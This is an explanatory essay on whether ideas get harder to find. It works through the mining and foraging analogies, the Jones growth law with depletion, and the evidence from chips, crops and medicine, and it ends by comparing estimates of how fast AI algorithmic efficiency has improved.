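# Innovation as mining: diminishing returns to algorithmic ideas and the pace of AI progress

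## What the mining comparison says

"Innovation as mining" treats ideas as a stock, like ore in the ground. Researchers take the ore near the surface first, and later finds take more labour. The name comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined the AI company Anthropic. He used the comparison to explain why science and art seem to yield less per person than they once did. It also applies to artificial intelligence, which improves partly through bigger computers and partly through better methods. If better methods become harder to find in the same way, progress from them should slow down unless developers keep putting more effort into the search.

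Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, contrasts mining with "conjuring ideas from thin air". On the conjuring view, the world owes an idea entirely to the person who had it. His example is the website ScienceHeroes.com, which credits scientists with every life their technology ever saved. On the mining view, whoever publishes an idea brings it forward in time and deserves credit for the time gained, since someone else would otherwise have had a chance to come up with something similar. Karnofsky accepts the odd consequence that being very far ahead of one's time may count as a miss. If an idea lay unused for fifty years, somebody else could have had it during those years and the world would have lost nothing.

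Karnofsky doubts that a clone of Shakespeare or Beethoven living today would reach the original's stature, though he thinks most people assume it would. He guesses that a modern Shakespeare would at best have a career like that of the screenwriter Aaron Sorkin.

### Depletion, replaceability and replenishment

The comparison bundles together claims that can be true or false separately.

Depletion is the claim that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more effort. Scott Alexander's blog post *Is Science Slowing Down?* illustrates this with chemical elements. In the 1670s one man discovered phosphorus by examining his own urine. Establishing that element 117 had existed for a few milliseconds took a rare isotope from Tennessee, two Russian facilities and a worldwide team of theorists.

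Replaceability is the claim that no particular person is essential to a discovery, because someone else would make it. Newton and Leibniz arrived at calculus independently and at about the same time, which is good evidence that either would have been enough, but it doesn't show whether the next piece of mathematics took more effort. A field might also run short of easy discoveries while each remaining one still needed a particular person. The clone test bears only on depletion. If the modern Shakespeare falls short, perhaps the good plots have been used up, but that doesn't show whether anyone else would have written *Hamlet*.

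Digging may also expose new rock, as when one idea makes others possible. In *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, Karnofsky allows for this in the arts. Each great work uses up options, because audiences give less credit to anything too similar to what they already know, but it also gives later artists more to work with, as *Romeo and Juliet* did for *West Side Story*. He thinks which effect is stronger depends on the audience.

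He remarks in passing there that film sequels are usually worse than the original, while software sequels are almost always better, because software has to be useful and nobody minds if it copies. A new AI model can likewise keep every trick that worked in the old one. So if ideas in machine learning do get harder to find, the demand for originality cannot be the reason. It would have to be because people try the easy improvements first, and the remaining ones are smaller or take more experiments to find.

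*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* summarises a 1998 model by the economist Martin Weitzman that treats replenishment more formally. In the model, a new idea comes from combining two old ones. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so the number of pairs grows faster than the number of ideas. But a pair yields a new idea only if somebody researches it enough and gets lucky. In mining terms, a field can have plenty of places left to dig even when each find takes a lot of work.

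Karnofsky's own evidence for depletion is weaker than the mining metaphor suggests. *Where's Today's Beethoven?* counts critically acclaimed figures in art and science from 1400 to 1950, then top-ranked films, albums, television shows and video games from later decades. The raw totals mostly hold steady or rise, except in film and modern music. In the data up to 1950, even output per head of population shows no clear decline. The decline appears once he divides by an "effective population", his estimate of how many people had the education and health to have a realistic shot at such work. He admits that this is very hard to estimate, and he does not particularly stand behind the figures for recent art forms. Critics' bias towards the past could also explain the decline, and he later wrote that he had undersold this explanation. Technologies with a measurable output are a better basis for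 an argument about AI.

### Foragers and tunnels

Alexander makes a similar comparison in his later post, *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument*, using foragers who have just set up camp. They strip the ground nearby on the first day and go a little further on the next, so the bare circle around the camp widens. Night limits how far they can go, as a lifespan limits a scientist. Some foragers are taller than others and can pick fruit close to camp that nobody before them could reach.

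Alexander's foraging comparison adds travel time to the mining one. Suppose fresh ground yields 100 points an hour and there are twelve hours of daylight. The first forager doesn't have to walk and collects 1,200 points. A later one who walks six hours to half-depleted ground collects 300 in the six hours left. Part-timers fall much further behind as the ground is depleted. At first, a weaver with two hours to spare collects a sixth of what a full-time forager does. Once the ground near camp is 99% bare, she gets 2 points, while a full-time forager who walks three hours to half-depleted land gets 450. Alexander uses this to explain why amateurs made so many early discoveries and make so few now, and why scientists should tend to be older when they make discoveries. Other people blame credentialism or the power of senior academics for the same trends. Alexander guesses that the causes are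 about 75% mechanical and 25% political.

The tunnelling version of the comparison is a reply to the foraging version. Humanity starts in a small cave inside a vast expanse of rock and digs outward. Digging exposes rock that nobody could reach before, and there is no reason to expect this rock to be harder, or its ore poorer, than the rock near the start. Each generation of foragers takes just as long to cross open ground, but later diggers can walk through a tunnel in a few months to a place that took decades to reach, just as learning an idea is much quicker than discovering it. They can also see where earlier diggers failed and avoid those places.

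How much new rock digging exposes depends on how many dimensions the space has. Along a line, the exposed face stays the same size as it is dug, so extra diggers barely help. On a plane, the edge of the excavation grows with the square root of the area dug out, and in three dimensions the wall grows with the two-thirds power of the volume. Similarly, the more directions research can take, the more people can work at once without getting in each other's way, though nobody knows how many directions there are.

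These pictures lead to different expectations about new fields. Karnofsky expects a surge of interest and high output, followed by declining output per person. Alexander treats a new field such as machine learning as an exception to the rule that the ground near camp has been picked bare. Newton and Einstein could not have made its discoveries because they had no TPUs, Google's AI chips. In his analogy, the foragers have found a cave full of mushrooms just outside camp and can briefly gather as fast as the first arrivals did. If so, the great discoveries in machine learning should come from younger people. Alexander looked at the winners of the top prizes, found mostly older pioneers, and concluded that he couldn't tell whether this was the case.

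In the tunneller's picture, opening a new field is an ordinary part of digging, and the best returns always come from questions that have only just become possible to ask. Fast AI chips, for example, were very hard to build, but some of the ideas for using them then came fairly easily. Both pictures therefore fit a young field full of easy finds, but they differ about what happens later. The forager expects the cave to empty, with no guarantee of another, while the tunneller expects each tunnel to run out as others open, so the average effort per find across the field could rise or fall.

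The foraging and mining comparisons also differ on famous old problems. In the foraging comparison, these problems lie close to camp, where only someone unusually tall will find anything. In the mining comparison, a question that is easy to ask and still open must lie in hard rock, because everyone who tried to answer it has failed. Slow progress on it therefore reveals little about how hard other problems are. If the mining comparison is right, anyone who tracks progress towards one long-standing goal will tend to see each advance take more effort, even when research as a whole is going well.

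Recent events fit the foragers' view somewhat better. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found marked changes of pace in mathematical discovery but none comparable in seven long records of algorithmic optimisation, including the strength of the chess engine Stockfish and the speed of training small models. Mathematics has many famous old problems, where a tunneller would expect slow progress. Alexander's version already allows for a newcomer tall enough to pick what everybody else had walked past. A tunneller can reasonably answer that a new tool makes hard rock soft, but that explanation comes after the fact.

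### What the ore is in machine learning

An algorithmic idea is a change in how a model is built, trained or run, including its data, that gives more capability from the same computing power. The best-known example is the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. It relates all the items in a passage to one another directly, whereas the LSTM, the design it replaced, read text one item at a time and kept a running memory.

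Another case involves how developers divide a fixed budget between model size and the amount of training text, rather than a new design. The rule the field first followed, Kaplan scaling, got this balance wrong, and the "Chinchilla" rule corrected it in 2022. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, names these two changes as the ones whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took years because the mistake probably made little difference until training runs became huge, and because the experiments that exposed it were expensive. If so, researchers found the correction soon after it began to matter, which is roughly what replaceability predicts.

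Data also counts. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while developers now filter their training text heavily and use other models to write some of it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of the gains, which makes the usual label, "algorithmic progress", somewhat misleading.

Researchers compare ideas as different as these by how much computing each one saves. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an example from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which an idea lets a developer reach a given score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. The idea halves the computing needed, so efficiency doubles. Amodei says the leading companies regularly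 find such efficiency gains, often of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times.

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the developer in Amodei's example still spends $10 million, it gets a model that would have cost $20 million under the old method, so its effective compute has doubled with no extra chips. If it also triples its chips, its effective compute rises sixfold.

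The measure has limitations. It treats an idea as saving the same fraction of compute at every scale, which Epoch AI calls an oversimplification. The size of the saving is unclear even for the Transformer, where *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts it between 3 and 46 times. Some changes, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers, are hard to express as a saving at all.

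### What would count against it

If ideas in machine learning do not run out, each improvement should take about as much research as the one before. If improvements take less research as the field matures, new ideas are appearing faster than old ones are used up, and the mining comparison is misleading on its most important point, that ideas get harder to find.

Whether researchers have become less productive depends on what counts as one improvement. Alexander describes a dispute over transistors, where the number that fits on a chip grew by about 35% a year while the number of researchers rose eighteenfold from 1971. Each researcher had become eighteen times less productive if output is measured in percentage growth, but no less productive if it is measured in transistors added. Michael Webb, one of the economists who compiled the figures, defended the percentage measure in conversation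 at a conference. He argued that a new material that makes room for 5% more transistors does so whether the chip held a hundred before or a million, so it makes sense to measure a discovery as a percentage. The same reasoning applies to AI, since an idea that halves the cost of training does so for large and small budgets alike, at least where the saving does not depend on scale.

The economists' test is demanding. As the OECD puts it, if ideas are not getting harder to find, a constant effective number of researchers should be able to produce exponential gains. (The "effective" number is how many scientists the whole research budget could hire, so it includes money spent on equipment.) Many researchers do not adopt this framing. Alexander thinks it was never plausible that a field would pass such a test. In *Is Science Slowing Down?* he points out that if economic growth had kept pace with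 the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50% a year.

New ideas could also take more effort to find for reasons other than depletion. The best people may already be in a field when it expands, so that newcomers add little, or institutions may have got worse at letting researchers work. Alexander rejects both explanations because the pattern spans too many centuries and appears in sport and art as well as science. This is a fair reply about science as a whole, but it is less convincing for a single young field that has hired very quickly, where we would expect newcomers to be less productive on average whether or not ideas were being depleted.

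The speed of progress doesn't show whether ideas are getting harder to find, because progress can accelerate even if they are. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that ideas do get harder to find but people also get better at finding them, and that progress has sped up over the long run because the second effect generally outweighs the first.

The mining comparison risks fitting any result, because rising effort per gain can be read as depletion and falling effort as a breakthrough into a new tunnel. Testing it therefore requires choosing the field and the measure of performance in advance, then counting the effort that went into each gain. Economists do part of this with a growth equation that has separate terms for research effort and depletion.

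## How depletion works as an equation

The equation that economists use for depletion began as a correction to an earlier model. In 1990 Paul Romer described an economy in which a fixed number of researchers produces steady percentage growth forever, so a country that permanently doubled its research workforce would double its growth rate. Romer acknowledged that a larger stock of knowledge might make discovery harder, but he saw no sign of this in recent history. In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones objected that the industrial economies had taken on far more researchers without growing any faster, contrary to the model's prediction. He kept much of Romer's model and added a term for depletion.

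With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, the Jones law is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is how fast efficiency is rising at a given moment. On the right, δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace and depends on the units. R^λ is research effort adjusted for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5, because some researchers repeat each other's work.

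The last term, A^(1−β), is the effect of past progress on present progress. It is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

If β is zero, A drops out of the right-hand side and only effort matters, as in Romer's model. If β is 0.5, a field that has become four times as efficient grows half as fast with the same effort. At β = 1, the same effort adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Above 1, even the absolute gains shrink. If β is below zero, each advance makes the next one easier, and a team of constant size would progress faster and faster. (Jones wrote φ, phi, for 1 − β, so in his notation φ = 1 is the case without depletion.)

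β measures only the net effect of past progress on present progress, so it can't distinguish the ideas that past progress used up from the new ones it made available. A field where both happen quickly may have the same β as one where little of either happens. New ideas that become available for an outside reason, such as cheaper computing, would instead appear as a rise in δ.

### Steady growth with depletion

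Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the equation by collecting every A on one side:

A^(β−1) × dA/dt = δ × R^λ

The left-hand side is now the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. Adding up both sides between two dates, t1 and t2, gives

A(t2)^β − A(t1)^β = β × δ × ∫ R^λ dt

where the integral is all the research between the two dates, after the allowance for duplication. So A^β, rather than A itself, rises in step with accumulated research.

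Suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 100 researcher-years. If β is 1, the second doubling takes 200 and the third takes 400. If β is 0.5, the first three doublings take 100, 141 and 200. If β is 2, they take 100, 400 and 1,600. In general, each doubling takes 2^β times as much research as the one before.

A field can keep advancing by adding researchers, even as each advance takes more work. In *What if we could automate invention?*, the economist Matt Clancy gives an example in which each step in technology takes twice as many inventor-years as the last. The number of inventors also doubles every hundred years, so technology advances one step per century indefinitely. If the number doubled every fifty years, technology would advance two steps per century. If it stopped growing, each step would take twice as long as the last.

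The algebra is just as short. The growth rate of A stays constant only if R^λ ÷ A^β stays constant, so effort has to raise the top of the fraction as fast as progress raises the bottom. That happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, or

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R = r × growth rate of R

When effort grows exponentially, progress tends to return to this pace. If efficiency grows faster than this, A^β outgrows R^λ and growth slows; if it grows more slowly, the reverse happens and growth picks up. A technology can therefore improve by the same percentage every year for decades while ideas get steadily harder to find, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart is evidence against depletion only if effort was flat too.

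On a path of steady growth, each doubling of effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. This multiplier is about 1.8 when r = 0.83 and about 3.7 when r = 1.89. If effort grows by 20% a year, efficiency grows by roughly 17% a year when r = 0.83 and 38% when r = 1.89.

An r above 1 means only that efficiency grows by a larger percentage than research effort does. Ideas still get harder to find if β is positive. For example, if λ is 1 and r is 1.89, β is 0.53, and each doubling of efficiency takes 1.44 times as much research as the one before. The threshold of 1 becomes important if AI systems do the research, because gains in efficiency then add to the effort.

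Very different fields can also have the same r. Little duplication with strong depletion (λ = 1, β = 1.2) gives 0.83, and so does heavy duplication with weaker depletion (λ = 0.5, β = 0.6). The two fields would look identical over decades of steady growth. But if effort suddenly doubled and stayed at double its old trend, the first field would immediately progress twice as fast, and the second only 1.41 times as fast. Both would eventually settle at 1.8 times the efficiency they would otherwise have had, but the first would get there sooner. Predicting what a burst of research would achieve within a few years therefore requires knowing λ and β separately.

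### What could make ideas harder to find

The Jones law describes depletion but doesn't explain it. One possible explanation is that researchers are searching for something rare. Jones, in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, credits Samuel Kortum's 1997 model with treating ideas as draws from a probability distribution. If each research project produces a design of random quality, and people use only the best design so far, then after ten projects the next has a 1 in 11 chance of setting a record. After a thousand, the chance is 1 in 1,001. These odds are the same for any continuous distribution, so new records always become rarer.

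How much the record rises depends on how quickly designs become rarer as they get better. Suppose that designs twice as good are always eight times as rare, as in a Pareto distribution. Doubling the record then takes eight times as many draws in total, so the cube of the record is proportional to the number of draws. This is the integrated Jones law with β = 3. In this model, β measures how scarce better designs are.

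In most familiar distributions, including the bell curve, good designs thin out faster than in a Pareto distribution. Steady exponential growth in the number of draws would then produce less than exponential progress, which is why Kortum argued that the Pareto distribution is essential. In a later paper, "Recipes and Economic Growth", Jones showed that combining ideas can produce exponential growth without it. Weitzman's model combined old ideas in pairs, but a recipe can use any number of ingredients. Ten ingredients make about a thousand possible recipes, and twenty make about a million. If quality follows a thin-tailed exponential distribution, the best of a million recipes is only about twice as good as the best of a thousand, but it takes only twice as many ingredients to get there. Exponential growth in ingredients therefore gives exponential growth in quality, even though almost every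 new recipe is worse than one already in use.

Somebody has to try the million recipes, though, and many of them may not be useful. Jones tells a story in which the economist George Akerlof hears a calculation of the number of possible combinations and asks how many of them "are like chicken ice cream".

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) present a similar model of automated search in *NOVA*, in which an AI system generates candidates, checks them, keeps the good ones and retrains on them. Some valid discoveries come up often and others very rarely. If their frequencies fall off as a power law with exponent α > 1, the work needed to find D different discoveries grows in proportion to D^α. With α = 2, finding twice as many takes four times as much work, because the system keeps generating things it has already found.

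Whether that amounts to depletion in Jones's sense depends on how each discovery changes efficiency. If each one adds the same absolute amount, then β equals α, and with α = 2 successive doublings of efficiency take 1, 4, 16 and 64 units of effort. If each one instead multiplies efficiency by the same factor, successive doublings take 1, 3, 5 and 7 units. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the difficulty grows far more slowly in the long run than it would under any fixed positive β. The Jones law is therefore one plausible form for depletion, but search theory does not guarantee it.

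Depletion can also come from the time it takes to learn what others have found. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2009 study by Benjamin Jones, another economist, who found that inventors had become older by the time of their first patent and that research teams had grown. If a forty-year career begins with ten years of study, thirty years remain for discovery. If reaching the frontier takes twenty years, only twenty remain, so the same number of people do a third less research there. This learning time resembles the walking time in Alexander's story of the foragers. The burden of knowledge and a shortage of good ideas would both give a positive β, but faster learning would ease only the burden of knowledge.

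### Chips, crops and medicine

Bloom and colleagues tested for depletion by measuring research productivity, which they define as a technology's yearly growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If β is zero, research productivity should stay constant.

For computer chips, Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from 1971 to 2014. The published version (2020) gives the eighteenfold rise in chip researchers that Alexander discussed. Research productivity halved about every ten years. The size of the fall depends on which research spending is counted. It is 8-fold on the most conservative measure, which counts a firm's research only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and 352-fold when only Intel and AMD are counted.

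The blog Nintil takes Intel's figures as a hint that some companies may have become worse at finding ideas. But Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its figures largely reflect its growth from a small company into a giant. Even the 8-fold figure for the whole industry leaves a large fall to explain.

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Between 1969 and 2009, effective research on better seeds rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans and about 6-fold for wheat. Cotton is an exception if research on pests and weeds is included, because its research effort then rose only 1.7-fold and its research productivity went up.

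Research productivity has declined less steadily in medicine. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by publications and clinical trials, and output by years of life saved. Cancer research became more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then less productive. In 1985 each clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. For breast cancer the figure fell from around sixteen years to less than one. New drugs per effective researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, leaving a fivefold drop between 1970 and 2014.

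A Jones law with a fixed δ and β cannot produce a rise followed by a fall. Perhaps early cancer research opened up possibilities faster than it used them up, or perhaps its benefits took years to reach patients. Either way, a field's early record may not reliably predict its later β.

The table gives some of the 2017 estimates, which assume that λ is 1. The last column, 2^β, is how many times as much research effort each doubling takes as the one before.

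| Case | Change in research productivity per year | β | Relative cost of each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Sales of US public companies, three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009, including crop protection | −6.2% | 4.5 | 23 times |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009, including crop protection | +1.3% | −0.9 | 0.5 times |

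Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though depletion was much milder. This is because research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of the technology. Chip density grew by 35% a year with a β of 0.2, so research productivity fell by 7% a year. In the wider economy, productivity grew by about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5%, which implies a β above 3. Output per researcher can therefore drop steeply in a fast-moving field even when depletion is mild, so the drop alone doesn't show how hard ideas are getting to find.

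β also depends on the measure of progress. If a chip's usefulness rose with the square root of its transistor count, β for usefulness would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. Comparing chips with corn is therefore less informative than it looks, although a change of units like this leaves the sign of β alone. The assumption about λ matters in a similar way. Bloom and colleagues defend it partly on the grounds that less talented researchers earn less, so that a measure based on spending already gives them less weight. If λ were really 0.5, the estimates of β would roughly halve, and depletion would still be there.

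The choice of cases is a more serious worry. Bloom and colleagues considered many technologies but kept only those where they could match the research to the result. They gave up on the price of light, for instance, because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to its fall. This leaves narrow technologies with well-defined goals, where we would most expect ideas to run out. Researchers might meanwhile be developing new kinds of technology elsewhere, as when electricity followed steam.

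The figures for the whole US economy are meant to address this. They measure total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour, capital and other inputs. Since the 1930s, effective research has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. New technologies arrived throughout, but not fast enough to keep growth proportional to research effort. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that opening new fields might not have become harder if all the extra researchers worked on improving existing products while a constant number looked for new kinds of product. They consider this unlikely because they see no clear reason for the second group to stay the same size as the population grows.

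*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy's review of later work, reports that research productivity fell among companies in Germany and, much more steeply, in China. Results were mixed across Japanese manufacturing industries, and research became more productive in Germany's information services sector. Depletion looks like a strong tendency with a fair number of exceptions.

### Disputes over the evidence

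The dispute over transistors showed that the result depends heavily on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede part of this objection, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Clancy replies that growth models do assume constant absolute gains, but from constant *resources*, meaning people and their equipment. As an economy grows, the same number of people can afford better equipment, so their absolute gains should also grow, by enough to keep percentage growth steady. Clancy also argues that people have come to expect steady percentage gains, whether or not these are the natural measure, and that sustaining them takes more and more research.

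The data also limit the objection. When constant effort produces constant absolute gains, β is 1. For chips, β is well below 1, and each researcher now adds vastly more transistors than in 1971, so the objection is strong there. In the US economy, β is above 3. Research effort rose 23-fold while total factor productivity rose perhaps threefold, so absolute gains per researcher fell too. The medical figures count years of life and new drugs, not percentages, but they still decline after the 1980s.

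Researchers may also have shifted to goals that the case studies don't measure, such as crops that survive drought. Clancy finds it hard to believe that this explains the whole pattern. Between 83% and 95% of corn research would have had to move away from raising yields, and the share of chip research devoted to fitting more transistors on a chip would have had to fall from 100% to about 5%.

An article in the magazine Asterisk argues that ideas have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. A better seed, for example, doesn't raise average yields if farmers don't buy it. The article draws on *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which linked patents to census records for US firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research rose over that period. Asterisk reports a threefold increase per dollar in "breakthrough" patents, whose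 text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The article suggests that markets have become worse at rewarding innovation, because more productive firms take market share from less productive ones less readily than they used to.

Fort and colleagues also found that patenting had become more responsive to spending. When a firm raised its research budget by 10%, it gained about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and about 4.8% more by 2016. In the Jones law, this responsiveness corresponds to λ, whereas depletion would show up as a decline in patenting across firms after adjusting for each firm's spending. Fort and colleagues tested for that too, and their most direct evidence against depletion is that they found a significant long-term decline in only two of 18 versions of the analysis.

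But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas that matter most for growth may be ones nobody patents, and Erdil and colleagues add that changes in patent law can alter the count for reasons unrelated to research. Weak markets can't easily explain the record in chips, because the density of the best available chip doesn't depend on how quickly customers buy it. The same should be true of algorithmic efficiency. A developer can measure how much computing power a new training method saves before selling anything, so this objection is weaker for AI than for the economy as a whole.

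Fort and colleagues also make a criticism that is harder to answer. Anyone who chooses a different β for each industry and period can make the Jones law fit almost any record. Knowledge also accumulates over time, so anything else that slowly got worse, such as regulation or the quality of new recruits, would look like depletion. They cite work by Ekerdt and Wu in which research productivity falls because an expanding research sector draws in people who are less suited to it. This fall is temporary. Weighting researchers by their pay is meant to correct for the change in who does research, but it may not do so completely.

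A last alternative explanation is the size of research communities. In *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) model researchers who act at random moments. Anyone at the front of the field takes a new step, and anyone behind catches up by copying a leader. With N researchers, the front advances about √(2N/π) steps per unit of time, so 100 researchers take about 8 new steps and 10,000 take about 80. In the larger community, fewer than one action in a hundred is a discovery, and the rest are catching up by copying.

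Ideas don't get harder to find in this model. If each step is a fixed percentage improvement, the model is a Jones law with λ = 0.5 and β = 0. An 18-fold increase in researchers should then have made chip density grow about four times as fast, but growth stayed at 35% a year. So in this version, the need to keep up with colleagues explains only part of the fall in research productivity.

Nunn and colleagues also consider a case where researchers don't know who is ahead and copy colleagues at random. Progress then approaches a ceiling no matter how many people join, which could explain the whole record in chips without any depletion. The assumption isn't very realistic for chips, because firms can see which competitor has the densest one. But Chu and Evans provide some support for the general idea, finding that progress per researcher is slower in larger fields even when they are equally mature.

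Steady growth alongside rising effort looks the same whether depletion cancels out the extra effort or the extra effort never achieved much. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that effort makes no difference. A sudden expansion of research would be more informative. If depletion is the main obstacle, progress should speed up sharply and then slow again as the ideas newly within reach run out. If the main obstacle is duplication or the time people spend catching up with each other, progress should hardly speed up.

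## How fast AI algorithms have improved

Machine learning has been through an expansion of that kind. To judge whether its methods improved faster as a result, we need to know how quickly algorithmic efficiency rose, which nobody can observe directly.

### Retraining old models and fitting curves

The cleanest way to measure algorithmic progress is to train an old design and a new one to the same score and compare the computing each used. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in 2020 and found that newer designs could match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less computing, and that a Transformer could match a 2014 translation model with 61 times less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019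 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Retraining leaves little doubt about what caused the saving, but the target is fixed and usually old. An idea that helps only very large models, or that gives models a skill GPT-2 lacked, shows no saving in such a test. Few people outside the big companies could afford to repeat the test with recent models.

The alternative is to collect published results for many models and separate the causes statistically. *Algorithmic progress in language models* did this with 231 models. It starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a model's loss (how badly it guesses the next piece of text) from its size N and the amount of training text D:

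loss = a/N^p + b/D^q

where a, b, p and q are constants to estimate. To allow for better methods, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" versions that grow by a fixed percentage each year. A billion-parameter model from 2020 then counts as larger than a billion-parameter model from 2015, and the fit finds the growth rates that best explain the recorded losses. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two kinds of saving multiply. If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

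The preferred fit, out of about 90, gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three.

Developers adopted better methods and bigger computers at the same time, so curve fitting can't easily separate their effects on the loss. The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, called this assumption clearly false in a February 2026 piece for Epoch AI. He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill of MIT that, because of this assumption, the published growth rate could be as much as nine times the true one.

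A third method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less computing, and fit a trend line to them. This needs fewer assumptions, but the line is often based on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computing. Extrapolating from these two models alone would give a fivefold gain per month, or 244-million-fold per year.

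### A worked example

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat algorithmic progress as the growth in capability left after subtracting the effect of more computing. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task (judged by how long it takes a person) that an AI agent completes half the time. The calculation below uses round figures.

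Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every 7 months, or 3.3-fold a year. To convert this growth into compute, Whitfill and his co-authors compared small and large models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods barely differ. The horizon rose with the 0.454 power of training compute, so doubling the compute multiplied the horizon by 1.37. A 3.3-fold rise in the horizon therefore takes about 13.7 times as much effective compute. Physical training compute grew about 4-fold a year, so better algorithms and data account for the remaining factor of about 3.4 (13.7 ÷ 4).

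Their own estimate, which uses the figures for individual models, is 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. This estimate depends heavily on the exponent. An exponent of 0.32 instead of 0.454 would give 10-fold, and the 0.454 figure comes from only two families of models. Some evidence also suggests that the largest models gained less from extra compute than the smaller ones. If the same is true of frontier models, their exponent is lower and algorithms have improved faster than the 3.5-fold estimate implies.

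### Why the estimates differ

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI article is about 10-fold a year for all of training, over three times the rate in his 2024 paper. He presents it as a judgement and admits that it might be different on another day. Epoch AI also has a statistical estimate of about 6-fold, which uses an index that combines many benchmarks. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which draws lines through the models that reached each level with the least compute. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI.)

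| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 | Whole training process, through time horizon, 2019–2025 |
| Epoch AI, benchmark index | about 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Mostly pretraining, recent models |
| Epoch AI, Ho's judgement | about 10-fold | 2 to 50 | Whole training process, early 2026 |
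| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. A model first learns to predict text in a long stage called pretraining, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or to reason before answering. The 2024 paper leaves out post-training, and by one estimate that Ho lists, early reasoning models brought a roughly 10-fold gain in efficiency on science and maths tests. It is also uncertain which stages the 3.5-fold estimate covers. Cunningham and colleagues class it as covering the whole process, whereas Ho calls it mostly pretraining, because developers publish little about how much compute goes into post-training.

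The estimates also depend on which outcome is measured. The 2024 paper measured how well models predict Wikipedia articles and other standard text, while the later estimates use tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Developers train models for those tests, and training on thousands of exam-style questions will improve a model's exam scores far more than its ability to predict Wikipedia text.

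The highest estimates describe how quickly the compute needed to catch up with existing models falls. Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, called the teacher, and estimates usually leave out the compute that went into the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation saves compute for developers who are catching up, but it doesn't help anyone train a model better than the teacher. A 60-fold rate could therefore be right for those developers but much too high for the frontier.

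None of these estimates properly accounts for ideas whose benefit grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested particular innovations on small models and could trace less than 10-fold of a supposed 22,000-fold gain to them.

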